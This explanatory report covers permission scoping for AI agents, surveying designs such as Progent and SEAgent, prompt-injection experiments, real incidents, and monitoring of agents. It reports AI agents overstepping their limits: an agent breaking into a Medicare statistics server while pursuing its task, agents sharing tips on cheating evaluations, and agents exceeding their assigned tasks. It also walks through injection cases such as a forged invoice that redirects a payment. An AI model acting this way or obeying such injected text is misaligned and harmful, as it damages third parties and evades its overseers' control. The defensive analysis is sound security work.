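4. If the rules allow the call, the tool runs and the model receives the result. If not, the model receives an error message and can try something else.
5. The steps repeat until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts its check at step 3 because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. A malicious email may already have deceived the model by then, but the check does not depend on the model's reasoning.

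This protection covers only the calls that pass through the check. Progent can run as a proxy that relays calls between the agent and its outside tools, which requires no change to the agent's code. However, calls to the agent's built-in tools do not go through the proxy, so a developer has to add the check to the agent's code to cover them.

A restriction can also fail to reach the service that carries out the action. In an example from Wei and Xiong, a user's policy is "send this summary to Alice". The agent receives a credential that lets it send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so no check enforces "to Alice".

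### Least privilege before AI agents

Computer scientists began working on this problem in the 1960s. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that let a program perform particular operations on a particular object. A program that holds a capability can pass it on, ideally in a weaker form.

Saltzer and Schroeder published their rule of least privilege in 1975. Two related principles from the same tradition are that a system should check every access and refuse anything not explicitly allowed.

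Large organisations could not work out new permissions for every task an employee did, so from the 1990s many gave permissions to job roles instead. Everyone in accounts, for example, had the same access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that this compromise is unnecessary for agents, because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read.

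Wei and Xiong point out that earlier access control assumed that trusted code determined which requests a program would make. A payroll program, for example, makes the requests its programmers wrote. Agents create a new difficulty because they decide what to request after reading material that may include text from strangers.

### Four ways to define a scope

| Method | Example | Who usually decides | What it cannot tell apart |
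|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | Everything accounts staff might need | An administrator, once per role | One task from another |
| List of tools | May read invoices and make payments | A developer, or a model for each task | Safe and harmful uses of the same tool |
| Rules on arguments | May pay up to £1,840 | A developer, a user or a model | Identical calls with different consequences |
| Permissions derived for each task | Whatever "pay this invoice" requires | A model that reads the request | A genuine task description from a manipulated one |

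The last method can produce a list of tools or a set of argument rules, so designers often combine it with one of the others. It is useful because the same operation can be right for one task and dangerous for another. Shi and colleagues give the example of sending email, which an agent needs to do if the user asks it to send Alice an update. If the user only wants a summary of unread messages, an attacker could use the same tool to steal them.

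### Who writes the rule and what enforces it

Progent applies rules to the arguments of tool calls. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies central rules to the flow of information between tools. *SkillScope* rewrites the add-on packages that agents use. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes task-based scoping, which predicts the permissions each task needs.

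| Design | Who writes the rule | What enforces it | Where a language model takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, with optional fixed rules from people | A program that compares each call with the rules | Writing and updating the rules |
| SEAgent | People | A program that matches patterns of information flow | Helping to label tools, and choosing which past results to reuse |
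| SkillScope | A language model, after test runs | The agent's own language model, for the final decision | Writing the rule and applying it |
| Task-based scoping | People set the outer limits, and a trained classifier picks permissions within them | A service that withholds the other credentials | Picking the permissions |

#### Progent

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool. Each rule can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

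A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, so the policy may be too narrow. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the workplace messaging service Slack, so the model proposes a policy that allows three more tools. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which could cause the model to propose permission to send email as well.

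Progent uses an *SMT solver*, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Anything else needs approval, including a policy that merely swaps one recipient for another. Since every automatic change leaves a subset of what the agent could do before, its permissions can only stay the same or shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*.

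The guarantee is sound, but it is only as strong as the approval step, and it does not show that the first policy was right. Most of the paper's experiments tested the worst case, in which every expansion is approved automatically and nothing stops the permissions from growing. Only about 6% of updates in the tests needed approval, so asking a person to review each of those may be practical.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results might lead Progent to loosen them. This criticism describes Progent without the solver check, which stops policies from being loosened silently but cannot fix a bad policy or make up for a careless approver.

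#### SEAgent

SEAgent is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy governs every program in the system. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. SEAgent records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and looks for forbidden paths. For example, after an agent reads unvetted outside content, one rule blocks it from using any tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

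The rule engine matches paths without using a language model, but the result depends on the labels. Ji and colleagues would prefer developers to supply the labels, but in their evaluation a language model proposed them and people checked them.

If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. This is the opposite of Progent's default, so an attack nobody anticipated can go through. But the rule against acting on outside content can be too strict. If an invoice arrives through an email tool labelled as unvetted and external, the rule would block an honest payment as well as a fraudulent one. The operator could have SEAgent ask the user in such cases, and the result would then depend on the user's answer.

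#### SkillScope

SkillScope looks for actions in a skill that go beyond what the user asked for. One real skill, "deep-work", tracks a user's work sessions and draws a chart. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and the user's command history.

SkillScope generates tasks that would trigger a suspicious action, then runs the skill with and without that action. Language models judge whether the user's request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeds without it. An action is over-privileged if it was unauthorised or unnecessary.

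The necessity test keeps the rest of the skill's plan unchanged, so an action can count as necessary because that plan fails without it, even if a different plan would not have needed it. The separate authorisation test may still flag such an action.

SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when the user's task calls for it. The condition stays in ordinary language because users can phrase the same request in many ways. The agent's own model determines whether the condition is met, so a malicious document that has already misled the model can also affect whether it follows the restriction.

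#### Task-based scoping

Task-based scoping grants a permission only if the user's department is entitled to it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no fixed rule prohibits it. One such rule removes an agent's ability to make web requests if it can also read the database, except in the analytics department. The classifier must be more confident to grant a high-risk permission, such as reading a database, than a low-risk one.

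An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant the agent too much access. The other two checks limit the damage, since the agent still cannot get anything outside the department's entitlement or any prohibited combination. But a department's entitlement may be broad, so in the worst case the agent can have nearly as much access as the old fixed role gave it.

The classifier also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. In the follow-up evaluation, at one threshold setting, it granted an unnecessary permission in 23 of 100 test tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21. Better training would not fix every case, because some permission labels are too coarse. For example, `database_read` covers both harmless and confidential data, so the classifier cannot grant access to one without the other.

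### Exact rules and judgements about the task

"May read files in this folder" is a *deterministic* rule: the same request always gets the same answer. It has no recognition error at enforcement, because a file is either in the folder or not. The check must follow links, since a link in the folder may lead to a file elsewhere. A tester can list the whole match set by listing the files. The rule may still poorly reflect what the user wanted, for example when a payroll file is in the same folder as the report the agent needs.

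"Does this action fit the task?" is a different sort of question. Answering it means interpreting both the task and the action, so whatever answers it is a classifier with its own confusion matrix. SkillScope's language-model judge was tested on 737 cases that people had labelled:

| Judge's answer | 507 over-privileged cases | 230 acceptable cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Over-privileged" | 472 | 33 |
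| "Acceptable" | 35 | 197 |

It missed 7% of the over-privileged cases and wrongly flagged 14% of the acceptable ones. An attacker may succeed more than 7% of the time by trying different wordings until one gets through, much as an opponent can try different decoys against a munition. Rewording doesn't help against a folder rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the text that persuaded the agent to ask.

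All four designs use a classifier somewhere, even those whose final check is deterministic. Progent exactly enforces the rules its model writes, even mistaken ones. A reviewer should therefore check what input the model has received by the time it makes its judgement. Progent's first policy depends only on the user's request, which an outside attacker normally cannot change. Later updates are more exposed because, although the model decides whether an update is needed without the latest tool result, it receives that result when it writes the new policy.

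Another advantage of writing a rule in advance is that a person can read it before the agent starts. If a model judges each action as it comes up, the reviewer has no finished rule to inspect and has to rely on tests.

### One invoice under four scopes

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay invoice 4471 from Harlow Printing." The invoice is for £1,840 and arrived by email. The scope could take any of these forms, each tighter than the one before:

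| Version | What the agent may do | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed role | Anything an accounts assistant may do, including reading finance files, sending email, adding suppliers and making payments | Emptying the account, leaking payroll data or creating a false supplier |
| 2. List of tools | Read invoices and make payments | Paying any amount to anyone, or reading other suppliers' invoices |
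| 3. Rules on arguments | Read invoice 4471 and make payments of up to £1,840 with that reference | Paying £1,840 to a stranger |
| 4. Rules completed for this task | Read invoice 4471 and pay exactly £1,840, with that reference, to the account number printed on it | Paying a fraudster whose account number is on a forged invoice |

In Progent's style, the payment rule in version 3 would be

`allow make_payment when amount <= 1840 and reference == "4471"`

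and version 4 would require the exact amount and add a condition on the payee:

`allow make_payment when amount == 1840 and reference == "4471" and payee == "<account on invoice>"`

Each step removes dangers. Version 2 stops the agent from emailing payroll data, since it can no longer send email or open the payroll files. Version 3 limits the loss from any single payment to £1,840 instead of the whole balance. But none of these rules limits how many calls the agent can make, so even version 4 would let it pay the same invoice twice unless a separate limit prevents that.

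Version 4 is narrow, but its last condition comes from the document the agent is supposed to be checking. Suppose a fraudster has sent a copy of Harlow's invoice with a different account number. The agent starts with version 3, which allows any payee. After the agent reads the invoice, the model that updates the policy proposes restricting payments to the account printed there. The solver accepts this change without anyone's approval because it allows fewer calls than before. The agent then sends the correct amount, with the correct reference, to the fraudster, and the new rule would block a payment to Harlow's real account.

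Monotonic confinement holds throughout, meaning the agent's permissions only narrow. Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe "since it only removes permissions". It does limit what the agent can do, but here the fraudster has chosen which permission remains. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure in a smart-home agent. The agent followed the correct plan, which was to read a message and then grant door access, but it let in the attacker because the message contained the attacker's ID.

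The usual remedy is to take the account number from a supplier record that someone verified before the invoice arrived. The forged invoice then cannot redirect the payment, though the fraud can still succeed if someone has tampered with the record. Following the rule also does not show whether Harlow delivered the printing.

### From permissions to effects

A permission to make payments specifies only an operation, but the user cares about who receives the money. Wei and Xiong propose granting *effects* instead. An effect specifies an action, the thing it acts on, who receives it and, where relevant, how much. For the invoice, the grant would contain "transfer £1,840 from the company account to Harlow's account" rather than "use the payment tool".

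To enforce this, the system needs to know what a call will cause. Wei and Xiong rely on an *effect contract*, a signed list of everything a particular call could do, including its effects on third parties. If κ(c) is the contract for call c, and C is the set of effects the user has granted, the check allows the call only if

κ(c) ⊆ C

If the contract is complete, everything the call does is in κ(c) and therefore in C. The check rejects a call that has no known contract or whose contract no longer matches the tool's current version. The version matters because a tool can start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments.

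Wei and Xiong also prove that outside text cannot widen the grant, although it can influence choices within it. If the user has permitted disclosure only to Alice, an instruction in a document to "also copy Bob" has no effect, because the contract for sending to Bob falls outside C. If the grant names both Alice and Bob, the document may cause the agent to pick Bob.

Their model therefore controls which sources may settle an open choice by assigning each source a role that the source's own text cannot change. *Data* may inform the content of the work, *evidence* may settle a choice the grant left open, and *authority* may change the grant itself. If the emailed invoice is data and the verified supplier record is evidence, only the record can determine the payee, which would prevent the fraud that version 4 allowed.

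The proofs are short and correct given their assumptions, but the guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions. Someone has to produce a complete contract for every call. For outside services, Wei and Xiong expect people to assemble contracts from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and they accept that a wrong contract would break the guarantee silently. They have specified the system but not measured it in operation.

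Even a correct contract covers only the information the service has. A bank can certify that a call will move £1,840 to a certain account, but it may not know whether that account belongs to the company that did the printing or whether the debt is real. The account number is still a proxy for "the supplier we owe", just as a radar signal is a proxy for "an enemy radar".

Wei and Xiong treat payments as irreversible and would require new human approval for them, with one party proposing the payment and another approving it. The approval helps only if the approver checks the account against a source other than the invoice.

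### Narrow permissions that combine

A company may also divide the work between agents, for example by having one maintain supplier records and another use them to pay invoices. Each agent has a narrow scope, but someone who deceives the first can redirect the second's payments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses such combinations because it examines each agent's permissions separately.

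Parisel arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, divisions below it and individual records at the bottom. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In the paper's example, F is 1.75 for the most important pairs. A finance record and an engineering record share only a unit at depth 1, so d is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two records in different finance offices share a unit at depth 2, so d is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055.

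One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory counts this influence only when the distance spanned by the relevant actions reaches a threshold, θ. An agent's *effective autonomy* is everything it can do itself plus everything that the agents it can influence, directly or through others, can do. A system satisfies *least autonomy* if it meets three conditions:

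- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- Someone has explicitly authorised each counted influence.
- No two agents form a forbidden combination, such as one that can both influence another and approve its access.

Parisel proves two main results. The first is that the distance between resources is an *ultrametric*, which means that d(x, y) is never greater than the larger of d(x, z) and d(y, z). This makes the scores consistent with the organisation's hierarchy, but it does not show that a higher score means more harm. The second is that lowering θ, or examining a larger group of agents, never removes a warning about a forbidden combination. A cautious reviewer can therefore lower θ, though the list of warnings may become too long to be useful.

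These claims are modest, as Parisel acknowledges. The paper does not prove that following the theory prevents any particular attack, and it reports no tests on a real organisation. The security team chooses θ and the limit on effective autonomy, so the mathematics cannot show whether either is set correctly.

The invoice example shows how much the theory leaves out. Parisel's description of an action includes the resource and the operation but not the payee, so paying Harlow and paying a fraudster count as the same action. Reading a record and deleting it count as different actions, but they have zero distance between them because they involve the same resource. The model also leaves out financial loss.

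The theory might not flag the two finance agents either. If the payment agent reads supplier records in one finance office and invoices in another, the distance is about 0.055. That is below the example's threshold θ of about 0.22, so the theory does not count the influence. Lowering θ to 0.05 would include it, but the pair would still count as a forbidden combination only if the security team had recorded that changing a supplier record can release a payment, or had required the two offices to stay separate.

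## Testing whether a narrow permission contains an AI agent

Researchers test containment by giving an agent malicious text and counting how often harm follows. A low count doesn't by itself show that the permissions worked, because the model may have ignored the text or the tool may have failed for an unrelated reason. The permissions prevented the harm only if the agent made a harmful request and the service refused it.

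### Paired replay

Hagverdiyev's October 2026 experiment separately records whether the agent requested something outside its task and whether the service carried out the request. A deceived agent causes harm only if both happen.

Chance can also distort a comparison, because a language model may respond differently each time it reads the same text. Suppose an agent asks to delete a file in a run with broad permissions, but only to read it in a run with narrow ones. The narrow permissions look safer even though they did nothing. *Paired replay* avoids this by testing the same request under every setting:

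1. The agent receives a task and retrieves material that contains a malicious instruction.
2. It makes its next request, and the test software saves the exact action, resource and arguments.
3. The software restores the simulated files and accounts to their earlier state and submits the saved request with broad permissions.
4. It does the same with each narrower setting.
5. If the service refuses, the agent sees the refusal and makes one more decision.

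With broad permissions, a valid credential worked for any action. The narrow settings also checked each request against a list of actions and resources the task allowed. The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, email and payments. Five small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters attempted each scenario ten times. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise an inventory file, but the text it retrieved contained an instruction to read out the payroll file.

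| Model | Valid decisions after reading the attack | Requests outside the task | Carried out with broad permissions | Carried out with narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

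The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, about one for every three decisions. Broad permissions allowed 1,649 of them. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, such as naming a calendar that did not exist, so those failures are not evidence that narrow permissions work. The narrow permissions also allowed all 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading the attacks.

### What the zeros show

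The zeros follow from the experiment's design. Harm here means carrying out a request that is not on the list, and the narrow settings block exactly those requests. Any other result would have meant a bug, and Hagverdiyev says that he expected zero. The experiment confirms that ordinary software can enforce a list even when the model is deceived, but it does not show that people can write the right list for real work, because the researcher prepared each list in advance for a known task.

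Two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, made no requests outside their tasks in 487 valid decisions after reading the attacks. This is encouraging about the models, but it didn't test the permissions, because there were no such requests to refuse. The attacks were also simple and fixed in advance, so a determined attacker might do better.

A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates services such as banking and calendars. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. However, the agent completed its task in only 5 of the broad-permission runs and 6 of the narrow-permission runs, and in only 9 of 24 runs without an attack. An agent that often fails at ordinary work may also fail to carry out an attack, so the test needs repeating with a more capable agent.

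In the main experiment, the models' next decision after a refusal was safe 86% of the time under the simplest narrow setting. The rate ranged from 54% for Mistral to 100% for Qwen3, and none of these decisions caused harm. But doing nothing counted as safe, and the experiment did not measure whether the user got a correct answer.

### When software predicts the permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, the September 2026 test of task-based scoping, used 600 artificial tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. The researcher trained the classifier on 500 tasks and compared it with two alternatives on the other 100:

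| Method | Tasks given a permission they did not need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-frequency model | 33 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42 | 11 |
| Trained classifier | 23 | 21 |

These figures count tasks, so a task that lacks three permissions counts once. A missing permission can stop a task immediately, while an unneeded one does no harm until an agent misuses it.

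Changing the threshold reduced one type of error but increased the other. The strictest setting of the trained classifier denied a needed permission in 27 tasks. The loosest reduced this to 16 but gave an unneeded permission in 41. Before the experiments, the researcher had decided that a system for real use had to deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. No setting of either Claude or the trained classifier met both conditions.

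The paper's main result is more favourable. The full system removed 84.4% of the access that agents would have if each had all 15 permissions, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Limits based on the employee's department removed only 27.9%. But the measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At the setting that produced the 84.4%, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed. All the task descriptions were also honest, so the results do not show how the classifier would perform if an attacker wrote part of the description.

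### The cost to useful work

A narrow scope does little to hinder an agent when whoever writes it knows exactly what the task involves. Hagverdiyev's handwritten lists blocked no permitted requests and added little delay. A typical request took about 2 milliseconds with the simplest list and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program applied the rule.

The effect of restrictions on legitimate work varies more when a system has to cover many tasks. Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent, their system of central rules about information flow, completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. A rival system, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer and wrongly blocked up to 20% of legitimate cases in tasks that needed several tools. SEAgent's developers made this comparison themselves, so an independent one would be more convincing.

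Narrow permissions also work less well when instructions are vague. Hagverdiyev describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the user's wording. It completed 71 of 100 tasks without asking the user for further authorisation, and all 100 after researchers rewrote the unclear ones. A narrow scope therefore puts some of the burden on users, who have to specify details that a human assistant might infer.

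Broad rules against dangerous combinations of permissions can be especially disruptive to legitimate work. The September evaluation tested what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, leaving each agent with its department's full permissions minus any forbidden combination. The rules reduced the risk-weighted access of three departments by 12% to 14%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission should let most of these tasks proceed, but the researcher has not tested that design.

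### A permission check with small error rates

A check with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 10 fall outside their tasks. A classifier checks whether each action fits the task. It misses 2% of the actions outside the task and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Outside the task | Part of the task | Total |
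|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.8 | 50 | 60 |
| Allowed | 0.2 | 9,940 | 9,940 |

About 50 of the 60 blocks are mistaken because legitimate actions outnumber the others by 999 to 1. With so many false alarms, a person who has to review each block may start approving the blocked actions without looking closely. Cutting the share of legitimate actions that are blocked to 0.1% would leave about ten mistaken blocks and ten correct ones.

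The chance of a mistaken block also grows with the length of the task. At the 0.5% error rate, a task of 100 actions has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of at least one mistaken block, if errors are independent.

The check lets through an average of only 0.2 unwanted actions in 10,000. That would be reassuring if such actions arose by chance, but an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

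1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

An attacker needs 35 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding. Real attempts are not fully independent. Similar wordings may all fail for the same reason, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

An exact rule, such as a list of permitted files, does not have this weakness. A reviewer should therefore use exact rules for the most harmful actions wherever the task allows, and use a classifier only for actions that no exact rule can describe.

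### The confused deputy

Someone who lacks permission to do something may be able to have it done by a program that has permission. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after a case in which a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected area. A user told the compiler to save its output to a billing file in that area, and it overwrote the file. In a more recent example from Ji and colleagues, a phone app without access to the user's location obtains it through the system settings app.

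An AI agent is easy to trick because it acts with its user's permissions while reading text from strangers. In a system with several agents, an attacker can also trick one agent into passing instructions to another with more access. SEAgent stopped every attack in its developers' tests, including attacks of this kind.

A narrow scope reduces what a confused agent can do, but an injected instruction can still succeed within that scope. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare three suppliers' quotes and recommend one. The agent can only read those three documents, so its scope could hardly be narrower. If one supplier hides an instruction in its quote that leads the agent to recommend that supplier, the user gets dishonest advice even though every request the agent made was permitted.

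The same can happen with the content of a permitted email or the number of times an agent repeats a permitted action. In one of Hagverdiyev's early trials, an agent with a narrow scope made a legitimate payment twice. Paired replay would count all these cases as safe because it checks only the action and the resource, so the zeros in the experiment don't account for an important kind of harm.

Narrowing the scope further would not fix the problem in the supplier example, because the agent has to read the quotes to do its job. The user could check the recommendation against the prices, or have software extract the prices into a fixed format so that the agent never sees the rest of the text.

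### Incidents outside controlled tests

#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had asked the agent to research medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface.

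The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian government, which was still investigating, also had no evidence of access to personal information.

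Withholding credentials would not have helped, because the agent needed no account or password. A list of approved websites might not have helped either, since a list for research on medical spending would likely include an official source of Medicare statistics. A narrower rule that let the agent download published pages, but not write its own queries to the server, would probably have prevented the breach. It would also have blocked any statistics available only through queries.

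In the laboratory tests, the service that received a request also enforced the agent's scope. Here the server belonged to someone else and had a security flaw, so OpenAI would have needed to enforce the limit on its own side. Ji and colleagues' threat model also assumes that agents exceed their permissions only when malicious outside input prompts them to, but none of the published accounts mentions an outside attacker. Tests based on that assumption would not cover an agent that breaks in because it is trying hard to finish its task.

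#### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's internal AI tools. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool helped the hackers reach two more engineers' computers on 20 October. Segal also listed an "over-broad deployment permission" as another step in the attack.

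Binance's co-CEO, Yi He, later said the theft might be linked to excessive access the company granted while introducing internal AI tools. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that the final technical cause was still unknown. The company now plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026).

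Narrower permissions would probably have made the theft harder, but it is unclear whether restricting the AI tool alone would have stopped it. The public accounts do not include details of what the tool could do. The hackers also controlled engineers' computers, so they may have been able to use the engineers' access instead.

#### Incidents during testing

Outside testers found several cases of AI models hacking real systems during security evaluations in 2026. OpenAI describes two, which had different causes. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Blocking that access would have contained them but made the test less realistic. The testing company Irregular had intended to isolate its agents from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. Irregular's intended scope was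 already narrow, so it needed to check that the restriction worked.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents turned a public wiki into a message board where they shared tips on cheating in evaluations. Read-only access to outside websites would have prevented this. ABC News also reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to exceed their tasks. A narrower scope can prevent this only if the agents cannot change the scope themselves.

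### Broad permissions with good monitoring

Some of this evidence supports giving agents broad permissions and watching them closely. A person who assigns a long research or programming task often cannot predict what it will require. A monitor can also examine how an agent used a permitted action, which a list of permissions cannot do. Employers face a similar problem with staff. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US definition of insider risk as harm someone does through authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", and argues that programmes for detecting it should also cover AI.

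According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, OpenAI paused deployment after incidents with one of its models and added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of checking whether each one is allowed. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new monitor caught significantly more unwanted actions, and the company rated the remaining failures as low severity. This was a fairly easy test, however, because the developers already knew what the monitor needed to catch.

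A monitor's mistakes also interrupt less work. In the calculation above, 50 mistaken blocks could stop up to 50 tasks, while 50 mistaken alerts would only take up a reviewer's time.

The main disadvantage is delay. AINews reports that another OpenAI monitor reviews tens of millions of internal coding sessions and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 360 actions in that time, and a payment or a leaked document may be impossible to recover. OpenAI plans to add real-time blocking, but a blocking monitor will also stop legitimate work when it wrongly flags an action.

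Monitoring can also miss a breach for much longer. OpenAI's security team did not document the Medicare breach until August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. Ax Sharma, a security researcher whom Coker quotes, concluded that companies need dedicated monitoring of running agents. The case supports that advice but also shows the danger of giving an agent broad access before the monitoring works.

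Organisations can combine access limits with monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute is tightening internet access in its tests and adding real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Binance is reducing staff access and spending more on AI-based detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

Most companies would be sensible to enforce exact limits on irreversible actions, such as payments and disclosures, and monitor the rest. The September evaluation describes an "observe-only" mode that could help them decide which actions to limit. In this mode, the permission check runs on real tasks and logs the actions it would have blocked, but lets them proceed. After a few weeks, a reviewer can count how many of those actions were legitimate. Because the mode offers no protection, the company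 should keep enforcing the exact limits on irreversible actions during the trial.

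## Adding limits on area, time, number of actions and supervision

Even with a well-chosen target class, an autonomous system will still engage some targets by mistake. The class also does not limit how long the system runs, how far it searches, how often it acts or who is nearby when it makes a mistake. A reviewer can add a separate limit for each.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorted the available controls into three groups:

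- controls on the weapon, such as its target types, its area and time of operation, and fail-safe mechanisms
- controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out
- controls through human supervision and the ability to intervene

The target class belongs to the first group, controls on the weapon. The report expressed doubt that these controls alone could ensure lawful use in most of today's conflicts. It also examined fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination of controls suited them all.

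Diplomats have since taken up much of this scheme. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) called in its 2023 report for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft also lists limits on the number of engagements, but it was weaker on the target class itself. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) was still asking states to add a rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

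Each limit has a counterpart for AI agents:

| Limit on a weapon | What it changes | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller area | Fewer lookalikes to meet | Access to fewer folders, accounts or websites |
| Shorter activation | Less time for lookalikes to arrive | A credential that expires |
| Cap on engagements | Less damage from a repeated error | A spending cap or a limit on requests |
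| No civilians present | Less harm from each mistake | Operations that someone can undo |
| Supervision | A chance to stop a run of errors | Human approval of selected actions |

### Less area and less time

In the earlier example of a munition searching 50 km² with an α of 0.01, confining the search to the 10 km² around the target lowers the chance of a false engagement from 0.25 to about 0.06. If the target is outside that area, the munition will not find it, but the chance of a false engagement is still only about 0.10.

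Time matters separately from area because objects can move into the area. Suppose a radar-seeking munition such as the Harpy circles an area that has one lookalike radar on average at the start, and ships bring another every two hours. The munition mistakes one lookalike in ten for an enemy radar and finds no real target. The chance of a false engagement is about 12% after half an hour and about 42% after nine hours, the longest flight the Harpy's maker advertises.

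The commander's information also goes out of date. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that civilians will enter the area or soldiers will surrender. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, some sea mines shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stay active as long as their batteries last. States agreed as early as 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them.

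An expiring credential similarly limits how long an AI agent can act, and therefore how many actions it can take. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 180 actions with a credential that lasts 15 minutes, and 5,760 with one that lasts eight hours. A short expiry also helps if someone steals the credential or forgets to cancel it. But it does little to prevent harm that takes only one request, such as paying a forged invoice.

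### A cap on the number of actions

Recognition errors tend to repeat, and limiting the target class cannot prevent this. If one tractor matches the profile for a missile launcher, the next one probably will too. If the system can attack only twice before a person has to renew its permission, it can mistakenly destroy two tractors at most.

The harm a cap can do depends on the system's job. A munition that searches for targets may miss some if it stops early, but a ship's gun limited to two engagements would leave the ship exposed to the other six missiles in an attack of eight. Caps are therefore better suited to searching munitions than to last-ditch defences.

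A spending limit for AI agents has to cover their combined spending. An agent allowed to pay only Harlow's £1,840 invoice could still pay it twice, and a total limit of £1,840 would prevent that. If a company gives ten agents that limit each, it can still lose £18,400.

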